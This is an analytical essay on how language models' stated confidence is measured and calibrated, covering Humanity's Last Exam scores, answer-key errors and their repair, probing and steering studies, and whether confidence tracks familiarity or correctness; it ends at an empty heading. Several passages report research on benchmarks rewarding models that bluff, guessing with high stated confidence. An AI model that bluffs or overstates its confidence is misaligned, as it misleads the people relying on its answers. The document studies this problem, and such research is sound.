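The specialists already knew the answers, so HLE tests whether a model can solve hard problems, not whether it can discover anything. It also leaves out much of what mathematicians do. Answers have to be short enough for automatic marking, and reviewers were instructed to give the lowest score to questions that asked for a proof. A model can therefore get full credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

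The organizers removed questions that a web search easily answered, so models' correct answers in early 2025 were probably not copied. This is less certain for newer models, because the questions and answers have been public since then.

Choosing questions because models failed them also makes those models look more overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated model rates 1,000 of its answers at 80% and gets 800 right. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model will appear to have 80% confidence and no correct answers. In practice, answers vary from run to run, so a model gets a few of these questions right on a second attempt. The filter still makes HLE a harsh test of calibration, especially for the models used to select the questions. Open problems in mathematics go through a similar filter, because the ones that familiar methods can solve don't stay open for long.

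### From a percentage to an error score

The instructions ask each model for an explanation, an answer and a "confidence score between 0% and 100%" for that answer, so the model gives its confidence after attempting the question. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the answer key and copies out the confidence score. If the response doesn't include a score, o3-mini records 100%.

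HLE summarizes the results as a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It differs from ordinary calibration error only in that one squares each group's gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The ten solutions in the earlier example, rated at 0.9 and 0.8, had a calibration error of 0.66. Their RMS error is 0.72, or 72 on HLE's scale of 0 to 100.

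The table gives the results Phan and colleagues reported for eight models. The last column is the sum of the first two and is not in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | 89 |
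| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5 | 73 | 82 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4 | 80 | 93 |

The last column is a ceiling on the model's average confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot be larger than the RMS gap, so

$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{RMS error}$$

For seven of the eight models, the ceiling is close to 90%. A model that stated 90% confidence after every answer would have produced almost the same figures.

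GPT-4o's RMS error also sets a lower limit on its average confidence. No gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 100 points, so an RMS error this high is possible only if most of the gaps are very large. Since GPT-4o's accuracy was 2.7%, its average confidence must have been above 75%.

The filter does not explain all of this overconfidence. Four of the models in the table (Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are not among those that Phan and colleagues list as used to select questions, and their errors range from 73 to 87. The errors of the four listed models range from 83 to 89. However, questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too, so the filter probably had some effect on the first group as well.

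Phan and colleagues report accuracy by subject but calibration only for all subjects together. On the text-only mathematics questions, o3-mini got 18.6% right, more than in any other subject. The overall calibration figure does not show whether its confidence was also more reliable in mathematics.

### Why the error falls as accuracy rises

A model can reduce its calibration error without learning anything about its own reliability. If it gives every answer the same confidence $c$, all the answers fall into one group, and the RMS error is just the distance between $c$ and the accuracy $a$:

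$$\text{RMS error} = |c - a|$$

If a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error is 82 when it gets 8% of the questions right and 44 when it gets 46% right. The error nearly halves even though the stated confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. A lower calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that a newer model is better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

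Some models on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, so comparing them avoids this problem. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, ranks models by accuracy and also publishes the RMS error for most of them. The table shows five entries as of 24 November 2026, with the ceiling on average confidence calculated as before.

| Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
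|---|---|---|
| 54.80 | 39 | 94% |
| 46.50 | 20 | 67% |
| 46.44 | 51 | 97% |
| 20.32 | 34 | 54% |
| 8.12 | 82 | 90% |

The second and third entries are tied on accuracy, which has a margin of about two points either way, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Accuracy cannot account for this difference, so the two models must use the confidence scale differently. The second entry's average confidence was at most about 67%. If the third entry was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average was between about 72% and 97%. The entry at 20.32% accuracy also has a lower calibration error than the most accurate model on the leaderboard. A model's accuracy on hard questions therefore does not by itself show how well it rates its answers.

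It is tempting to conclude that the model with an error of 20 is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but a low calibration error does not imply good separation. Two invented models with the same accuracy would produce the same pair of errors:

- The first rates every answer at 66.5%. Its RMS error is 20, and its AUROC is 0.5.
- The second rates every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 70%. Its RMS error is 51, and its AUROC is 1.

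The real models probably fall between these extremes, but the leaderboard does not report AUROC. Anyone with the individual answers and confidence figures could calculate it without collecting more data.

Scale Labs also keeps a private set of questions to detect models that have memorized the public ones, but does not report results on it. Memorization would affect calibration as well as accuracy, because a model that has memorized an answer can be both confident and right. Its confidence would then look more reliable than it would be on new problems.

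### Mistakes in the answer key

Like unit tests, HLE's answer key can mark a correct answer wrong. Many questions are so specialized that few people can check them, and Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, they offered rewards for reporting errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

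FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, published an audit in July 2025 titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review. In a sample of questions on biology, chemistry and health, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if the review had counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, which Phan and colleagues say is close to FutureHouse's method. They prefer to use several reviewers and let the question's author reply, because in several cases one reviewer knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% across all the public questions.

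Agreement or disagreement with an answer does not prove whether it is right. But even the lowest of these estimates matters for calibration. If 15.4% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that solved every question correctly and rated every answer at 100% would have a measured accuracy of 84.6% and an RMS calibration error of 15.4 percentage points. It would appear overconfident on HLE despite having made no mistakes.

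A flawed answer key can make a confidence signal look worse than it is, just as flawed tests can make one look better. Suppose a model rates 50 right answers at 90% and 50 wrong ones at 30%, for an AUROC of 1. If the key marks ten of the right answers wrong, the measured AUROC falls to 0.92, even though the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

### What happened when researchers repaired the questions

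In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each problem and its answer, several leading models made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged.

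In the second stage, two independent teams proposed corrections to the remaining questions that seemed repairable, and internal experts chose among these corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The last 689 stayed uncertain because the specialists disagreed or the necessary expertise was not available.

Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which is not used in marking, but others changed the answer. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asked how often the second model would accept a token if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, with the explanation that small differences in the chip's calculations could slightly change the probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is what the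 theory implies. With this revision, a model's high-confidence answer of "100%" would be marked right instead of wrong. The original author may have had real hardware in mind, though, so whether the revised answer is correct still depends on how one reads the question.

Among the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, more than 92% had valid problem statements, but 36.8% had invalid reference answers. A model could therefore solve such a question correctly and still be marked wrong.

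Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last column again adds accuracy and error.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 96 → 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 79 → 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 78 → 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 85 → 85 |
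| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 96 → 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 81 → 82 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 93 → 92 |

Every model's accuracy rose, and its calibration error fell by about the same number of points. Zhai and colleagues interpret the lower error as a more faithful measurement of how confidence relates to correctness. The same drop would also be expected if the models' confidence had stayed the same while more answers counted as correct under the key, and they found that average confidence on the full set hardly changed.

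The changes were much larger on questions with a revised problem or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Dividing the gain on all questions by the gain on the revised ones suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a revision that could affect the mark. This is higher than the 15.4% disagreement rate that Phan and colleagues estimated, although some revisions only clarified wording or corrected notation.

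Flaws in the problem statements lowered confidence a little. When Zhai and colleagues compared the original and repaired versions of these questions, average confidence was 1.8 to 11.1 points higher on the repaired versions, depending on the model. The models therefore seem to have detected, to some extent, that a question was ambiguous or incomplete. A wrong answer in the key cannot have this effect, because the model is not given the key.

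The repairs may also have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and sometimes to suggest corrections, although human experts made the final decisions. If several models made the same mistake and the experts accepted it, the revised key would count it as correct, raising the models' accuracy and lowering their calibration error. Checking the revisions against experts who had not seen any model's answer would help show how often this happened.

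### Newer versions of the exam

The organizers have also been revising the exam. Scale Labs reports that the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition, on 17 September 2026. It includes corrections from internal checks and outside experts, and it replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. For an overconfident model, correcting the answer key tends to raise accuracy and lower calibration error, while adding harder questions tends to do the reverse. Comparing one model's calibration error on HLE-Rolling with another's on the original exam would therefore be misleading.

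HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, followed on 22 September. The leaderboard summary on the Scale Labs website lists accuracies of 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2% for the top three models, the third of which is Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The summary doesn't include calibration error. HLE-Diamond's better answer key should make calibration figures more meaningful, so it would be a pity to drop them.

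### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that benchmarks encourage models to bluff. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, which included Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give it some credit, but possibly less than an answer containing factual errors.

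They consider a benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks will tend to get models that guess.

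Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" 0, but a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering is worthwhile only if the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $t$. Stroebl and colleagues used the same rule to decide when a program is worth submitting, but Kalai and colleagues fix the threshold first and derive the penalty from it. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (their paper gives 2, apparently by mistake), and 9 points at 0.9.

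To do well under this scoring, a model needs to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 46% of the questions right and the target is 0.75. If it answers everything, it loses an average of 1.16 points per question. If it uses its confidence to choose 30% of the questions, gets 90% of those right, and abstains on the rest, it gains an average of 0.18 points per question. If its confidence is the same on every question, it cannot make this selection, so the best it can do is abstain throughout and score 0.

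The proposal is more practical than asking for a percentage because evaluators can test the model at several targets and see whether it abstains more as the penalty rises, without interpreting a number written after its answer. But the scoring still depends on the answer key. At a target of 0.9, if an error in the key causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, the model loses 9 points as well as the point it should have earned, so such errors would distort scores much more than they do now.

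The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it does not fully explain why they state 90% confidence in those answers. HLE's ranking ignores stated confidence, so a model that guesses ranks the same whether it writes "5%" or "95%". Perhaps training that rewards confident-sounding answers also leads models to state high confidence.

Some evidence suggests that later training can damage calibration. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text and penalizes it for assigning the wrong probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the answer options matched its success rates well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The measurements did not cover confidence that the model stated in words.

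### Calibration error and hallucination

Phan and colleagues describe high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not measure hallucination. They give the example of a model that always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is 0 if every answer is wrong and 100 if every answer is right, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

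They are right about the measure alone, but the launch results also include accuracy. GPT-4o got only 2.7% of the questions right, which rules out the second case. With an error of 89, it must have given many wrong answers with high confidence, as Phan and colleagues were trying to show. The objection is stronger for the newer leaderboard, where accuracy is close to 50%. Some of the error there could in principle come from right answers with low confidence, and only the individual ratings would show how much.

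In the first case, the model's stated confidence can still help someone looking for correct new solutions. If a model writes a false proof but rates it at 0%, the reader can avoid spending a week on it. Kalai and colleagues accept that such ratings can be useful, but point out that some people ignore low-confidence warnings and that in many applications it would be better to withhold the answer.

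### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of changing the benchmark, developers can include confidence in the reward that a model receives during training. Kalai and colleagues cite a paper by Damani, Puri and colleagues from 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, on training language models to reason about their uncertainty. The Brier score offers a simple way to construct such a reward. With $y$ for the outcome (1 or 0), as before, and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

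$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $c$ is $2(p - c)$, so the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals $p$, the true probability that the answer is correct. If the model has an 8% chance of getting a question right, stating 90% confidence earns about −0.67 on average, while stating 8% earns slightly more than zero.

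The average reward with accurate confidence is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, a model could get the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and rating it at 0%, like the model in the first of the two extreme cases above.

This reward is also higher when a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. Its average reward is 0.25 if it rates them all at 50%, and 0.5 if it rates the right ones at 100% and the wrong ones at 0%, although the calibration error is zero in both cases. The model can get the extra 0.25 only if it has usable information about which of its answers are right.

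The calculation shows only what such training rewards. A model can learn to write lower numbers on difficult-looking questions without learning to check its reasoning. This would help on questions like those in the training set but might fail on a new kind of problem. Kadavath and colleagues had this difficulty with P(IK). A convincing test would therefore train a model on some subjects and measure its AUROC on others, preferably among answers to equally difficult questions.

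Errors in the answer key would affect this training too. If a key marks 15% of correct answers wrong at random, a model that is always right earns the highest reward by stating 85%. Problems that nobody has solved have no key, so the reward can't be calculated until someone can check the model's solution.

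## Whether confidence follows familiarity or correctness

A model's confidence can be accurate on average even if the model never detects a mistake in its own work. So confidence might depend on how well the model usually does on problems of this kind (the familiarity hypothesis) or on whether this particular solution is right (the correctness hypothesis).

### What each hypothesis predicts

Models usually solve familiar problems and often fail on unfamiliar ones, so the two hypotheses predict the same confidence for most benchmark questions. They disagree about the exceptions:

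| Case | Familiarity hypothesis | Correctness hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar-looking problem, wrong solution | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Unfamiliar problem, right solution | Low confidence | High confidence |

Open problems produce correct solutions that take an unusual route and wrong proofs that reduce the problem to a well-known theorem which doesn't quite apply. If a model's confidence follows familiarity, it will be low for the first kind and high for the second.

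A model can get a good AUROC on an ordinary benchmark even if its confidence depends only on how familiar the problems are. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 familiar problems and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Without looking at its solutions, it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every familiar problem and 0.2 to every unfamiliar one. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.85, which would be respectable in a published study. But within each group, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

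To test whether confidence follows familiarity or correctness, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. They can compare right and wrong solutions to equally familiar problems, or make a problem more familiar without changing whether the solution is right. Most studies measure difficulty instead of familiarity, because it is easier to count how often models fail than to find out what they saw in training. Unfamiliar problems are often hard, but a simple sum in strange notation is easy, and a famous unsolved conjecture is hard despite being familiar.

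### Confidence before and after solving

If confidence depended only on the familiarity of the question, it should be no better at predicting success after an attempt than before.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tested this on school word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP) and competition problems (MATH). Each model estimated its chance of answering correctly before solving the problem, then solved it and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of these estimates in mathematics.

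| Model | Before solving | After solving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Six of the seven models gained 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC after solving, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from chance to 0.79 and accounts for most of the average improvement among the commercial models in mathematics, but on logic questions its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

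Claude's gain in mathematics is hard to explain if its confidence depends only on the question. But a model could lower its rating without finding any error, because a solution that is long or full of false starts suggests that the problem was hard. Each model solved each problem only once, so the study could not compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

The set-up may partly explain the open models' small gains. These models had at most 32 tokens for their confidence reply, which left no room to recheck the solution in writing. The confidence prompt was also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions.

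The study also trained probes on the five open models' activations. In mathematics, probes that read the activations before the solution had an average AUROC of 0.634, and those that read them afterwards averaged 0.668. Another predictor, trained to reproduce the later probe's output from the earlier activations, reached 0.652 without access to any solution. The study calls this procedure future confidence distillation.

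About half of the small advantage from waiting for a solution was available from the question alone. The study reports this share as 31.7% in mathematics, perhaps because it averaged the figure over models. A gain after solving therefore doesn't measure how well a model checks its work.

A faulty argument can also lead a model to assign a high probability to the answer that follows from it. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that, on school-level mathematics questions, averaging token probabilities over the whole solution gave a lower calibration error than using the answer tokens alone. This held for every combination of model and dataset, although some of the confidence intervals overlapped. The model's uncertainty may therefore show in the token probabilities of its reasoning even when its final answer has a probability close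 to 1.

### Difficulty among answers that are all correct

One way to test whether confidence follows familiarity is to look only at correct answers. If a confidence signal depended only on correctness, it would be unrelated to difficulty among them. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, using 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC.

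They defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of seven other models that got it wrong. Including the model under study would create a correlation automatically, because its own mistakes would raise the difficulty score. They then calculated rank correlations between difficulty and ten signals of uncertainty. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

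The four main signals were disagreement between answers to reworded versions of a problem, semantic entropy, solution length and token entropy. Semantic entropy is high when repeated attempts at the same question give many different answers.

| Signal | All answers, HARP | All answers, E2H-AMC | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
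| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The last two columns combine the two collections. For three of the four signals, the correlation among correct answers is nearly as high as among all answers, so these signals contain information about the problem that is unrelated to whether the answer was right. The probability of success that the models stated before solving had weaker correlations, which were 0.39 on HARP and 0.29 on E2H-AMC with the sign reversed.

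This rules out the idea that the signals depend only on correctness, but they could still depend partly on it. A correct answer to a hard problem is also more likely to be lucky, so lower confidence in it would make sense if the model is predicting how well it would do on another attempt. Bao and colleagues held correctness fixed and let difficulty vary. Testing whether the signals also depend on correctness would require comparing right and wrong answers to equally difficult problems.

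A problem's difficulty for other models may partly reflect familiarity that models share, since developers train many of them on similar text. The rank correlation between difficulty for other models and human difficulty ratings was only 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC.

Bao and colleagues also used agreement across variants of the prompt to choose which problems to send from a small model to GPT-5.5. They sent problems with intermediate agreement, because GPT-5.5 may also fail on the hardest problems and isn't needed for the easiest. With a target of sending 20% of the problems, the system built on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% when the problems were chosen at random. That is about 12 more correct answers on a test of 280 questions. In the other three settings, the gain was one or two correct answers.

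### Rewording the same problem

Rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, but a model that relies on familiar wording might solve the original and fail on the reworded version. The disagreement signal in Bao and colleagues' study comes from an experiment that reworded problems.

For each problem, a language model wrote seven variants, and a separate query asked whether each was equivalent to the original. On HARP, the variants were:

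- the same problem in different words
- the conditions in a different order
- equivalent mathematical notation
- an outline with headings such as "Given" and "Task"
- a dialogue between two people
- a different layout of the answer options
- a Chinese translation

The model under study answered all seven, which gives $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ pairs of answers. With $n_a$ for the number of variants that received answer $a$, the agreement score is

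$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{21}\sum_a \binom{n_a}{2}$$

and the disagreement signal is 1 minus this score. Missing answers never count as matching.

One problem asks for the value of $z + 6/z$, where $z$ is a complex number satisfying $12|z|^2 = 2|z+2|^2 + |z^2+1|^2 + 31$. Qwen3-8B correctly chose option E on the original problem. On the seven variants, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Only four of the 21 pairs of variant answers match, so the disagreement is 0.81. Although Qwen3-8B solved the original, three quarters of the reference models failed on it, so the disagreement is a reasonable sign that the problem was hard.

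On another problem, Qwen3-8B had to find $(x+2)^2$ given that $\sqrt{x+2} = 2$. It chose the wrong option on the original and the right one on all seven variants. The disagreement is zero, which would suggest maximum confidence. The signal correctly indicated that the problem was easy but did not detect that the original answer was wrong.

Counting how many variants agree with the original answer would expose the mistake in the second example, where none do. But in the first example, only two of the seven variants agree with the correct answer, while three give the same wrong one, so trusting the most common answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. These two examples were chosen to illustrate different combinations, so they do not show how often either outcome occurs.

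Rewording is also a limited test of familiarity, because a remembered answer to the original is still right for every variant. A stricter test changes the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door from the other two. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times in three. If the host instead opens one of the other two at random and it happens to be a losing door, switching wins only half the time. A model that recognizes the puzzle may still answer "two thirds". If confidence follows familiarity, accuracy should fall on such altered problems while confidence stays high, so an experiment has to record both.

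### An internal estimate of success

A model's activations may contain better information about whether it will be right than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a linear probe to predict this success rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate.

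A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each linear probe has a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has useful information about its chances of success but does not use it when stating its confidence.

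The evidence for this separation is suggestive, but directions at right angles do not have to give unrelated readings. If $h$ is the vector of activations, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ across questions, and the probes have directions $u$ and $v$, then

$$\text{Cov}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = u^{\top} \Sigma\, v$$

This can be well above zero even when $u^{\top} v = 0$, because different parts of the activations often rise and fall together. A supplementary analysis compared sets of ten directions instead of single ones and also found little more overlap than between random sets. The calibration errors show the gap between the two quantities more clearly. Before any intervention, stated confidence on the MATH problems had a calibration error of 14.9 to 36.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

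Miao and Ungar reduced this error by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it runs. For each question, they used the first probe to predict the success rate and then steered the model to state about that level of confidence. The error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These large improvements are in estimating how often the model solves each question, not in telling its correct solutions from its wrong ones. If a model solves a question in 15 of 50 attempts, the method aims for a confidence of 0.3 on all 50. The reported Brier scores, which fell to between 2.1 and 3.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, seem to compare average confidence with the success rate for each question. A confidence of 0.3 would get a perfect score of 0 on that measure, but a score of 21 when compared with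 the individual outcomes. The probe's success is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis because the probe used only information available before the model began its solution.

Miao and Ungar also compared the directions for high confidence and high accuracy using differences between average activations instead of probes. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect", but it doesn't clearly show that solving a problem interferes with judging it. Their combined prompt tells the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, so the model had no finished reasoning to mislead it. The effect may come from the instruction to solve the problem, and it is little evidence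 of how a model would rate a completed proof.

### Real bugs and unfamiliar variable names

One can test whether a confidence signal detects mistakes by giving a model correct and incorrect versions of the same solution. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did this with programs, mostly using Qwen3-8B. They were looking for an internal signal of whether the model is on the right track.

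The researchers found the signal using a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games in which the player discovers the rule. In the first paragraph after the discovery, the researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the text after the dash, where success was already certain, and subtracted the average over the text before it. They call the resulting direction the value axis. On games with 25 new rules, it separated the text before success from the text after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

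The direction was also related to confidence in mathematics. Qwen3-8B attempted 455 problems from AIME, an American competition, and then said whether it thought its answer was correct. The signal just before this reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. This AUROC measures how well the signal matches the model's own opinion, which may be wrong, so it doesn't show that the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

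The signal dropped just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering the model towards higher values of the signal made such changes less common. A high value therefore makes the model more likely to continue with its approach, whether or not the approach is sound.

The test on programs compared correct solutions to 225 coding problems with versions containing a bug inserted by GPT-4, and with versions that had syntax errors, shuffled lines or single-letter variable names. The originals had a higher average value than each kind of altered version. The gap between the averages, divided by the spread, was 1.05 for shuffled lines and 0.69 for single-letter names, and smaller for inserted bugs and syntax errors.

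If the variables were renamed consistently, the program still did the same thing, yet the signal fell more than it did for a bug that made the program fail. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this, and the result resembles the preference for common-looking code when programs are ranked by likelihood. But the signal also fell somewhat with the bug, which suggests some sensitivity to correctness. Poor variable names may also have lowered the signal because they are bad style, and a model with a broad sense of "doing well" could reasonably respond to that.

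Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues changed familiarity while keeping correctness the same. They trained the model further on most of GSM8K or most of a set of science questions, and measured the signal on the reference answers to the held-out questions before and after. The signal rose on the benchmark used for training but not on MATH-500, a different set of mathematics problems. Correctness cannot explain the rise, because the answers did not change. Measuring the signal on wrong answers written in the same style would show whether training made the model more confident only in right answers or in any answer that resembled the benchmark's.

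Training can also raise the signal for reasons unrelated to mathematics or code. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from lists. The chosen word had the highest signal value in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. When 20 of these copies had to use their preferred word in function and variable names, which are no evidence that a program works, they wrote fewer comments. The original model also wrote fewer comments when the researchers raised the signal directly.

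### Confidence in mistakes on easy problems

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that confidence will be high on problems that look easy, even when the answer is wrong. A theory of decision-making from neuroscience predicts the opposite. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory on models that can process images.

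In the theory, a decision between two options depends on an internal quantity $d$, which is the true evidence $\Delta$ plus random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is positive when the first option is right. The system chooses the first option if $d$ is positive and the second if it is negative, and its confidence increases with the distance of $d$ from zero. When the evidence is strong, the system makes a mistake only if the noise is large enough to outweigh it. Such noise is rare and usually only just large enough, so $d$ is close to zero and confidence is low. The table shows the average distance of $d$ from zero when the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

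| Strength of evidence | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 (easy) | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the task gets easier, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. If confidence only reflected how easy the task looked, it would rise on both.

Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the difference between the scores it gave to two possible answers. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged which of two patches had higher contrast, its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence when it was right (a slope of 8.08) and fell when it was wrong (−1.11). The same pattern appeared in nearly every combination of model and simple visual task. It also appeared when models judged which of two cities had more people, a task on which Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time. At least for simple choices, then, confidence can depend on the particular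 answer as well as on the difficulty of the question.

The pattern did not hold on harder visual questions, which asked models to count objects or say whether an object was present in a blurred image. As the images became clearer, confidence in right answers rose, but confidence in wrong ones stayed roughly flat in three of the four analyses and rose in the fourth. Confidence still predicted correctness among equally blurred images.

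Bao and colleagues also found that all four of their main signals showed slightly less uncertainty on easier problems even when the answer was wrong, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. The correlations are small, though, and three of the signals are quite unlike a difference between answer scores. Kumaran and colleagues also caution that the theory predicts falling confidence on mistakes only if the experimenter knows what evidence the model is using. Researchers can adjust the contrast of an image precisely, but they have no comparable measure of the evidence for a proof.

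A thought experiment in the same paper explains how familiarity could enter an otherwise sensible judgment. A model has to decide which of two items it has encountered more often during an experiment, but it cannot separate this from how familiar the items already were. Its internal quantity then becomes

$$d = e + f + \varepsilon$$

where $e$ is the evidence from the experiment and $f$ is the earlier familiarity. If $e = -1$ and $f = 3$, then $d$ is about 2, and the model will confidently choose the wrong item. It has made no error in turning evidence into confidence, but some of what it treats as evidence is irrelevant.

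The same could happen with mathematical proofs. Arguments that resemble published proofs are probably right more often than unfamiliar ones, so resemblance is useful evidence on textbook exercises. It may be misleading on an open problem, where the standard arguments have usually failed already. A model could then be well calibrated on exercises but overconfident about research, even if it calculates its confidence the same way for both.

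### Probes and solutions new to the field

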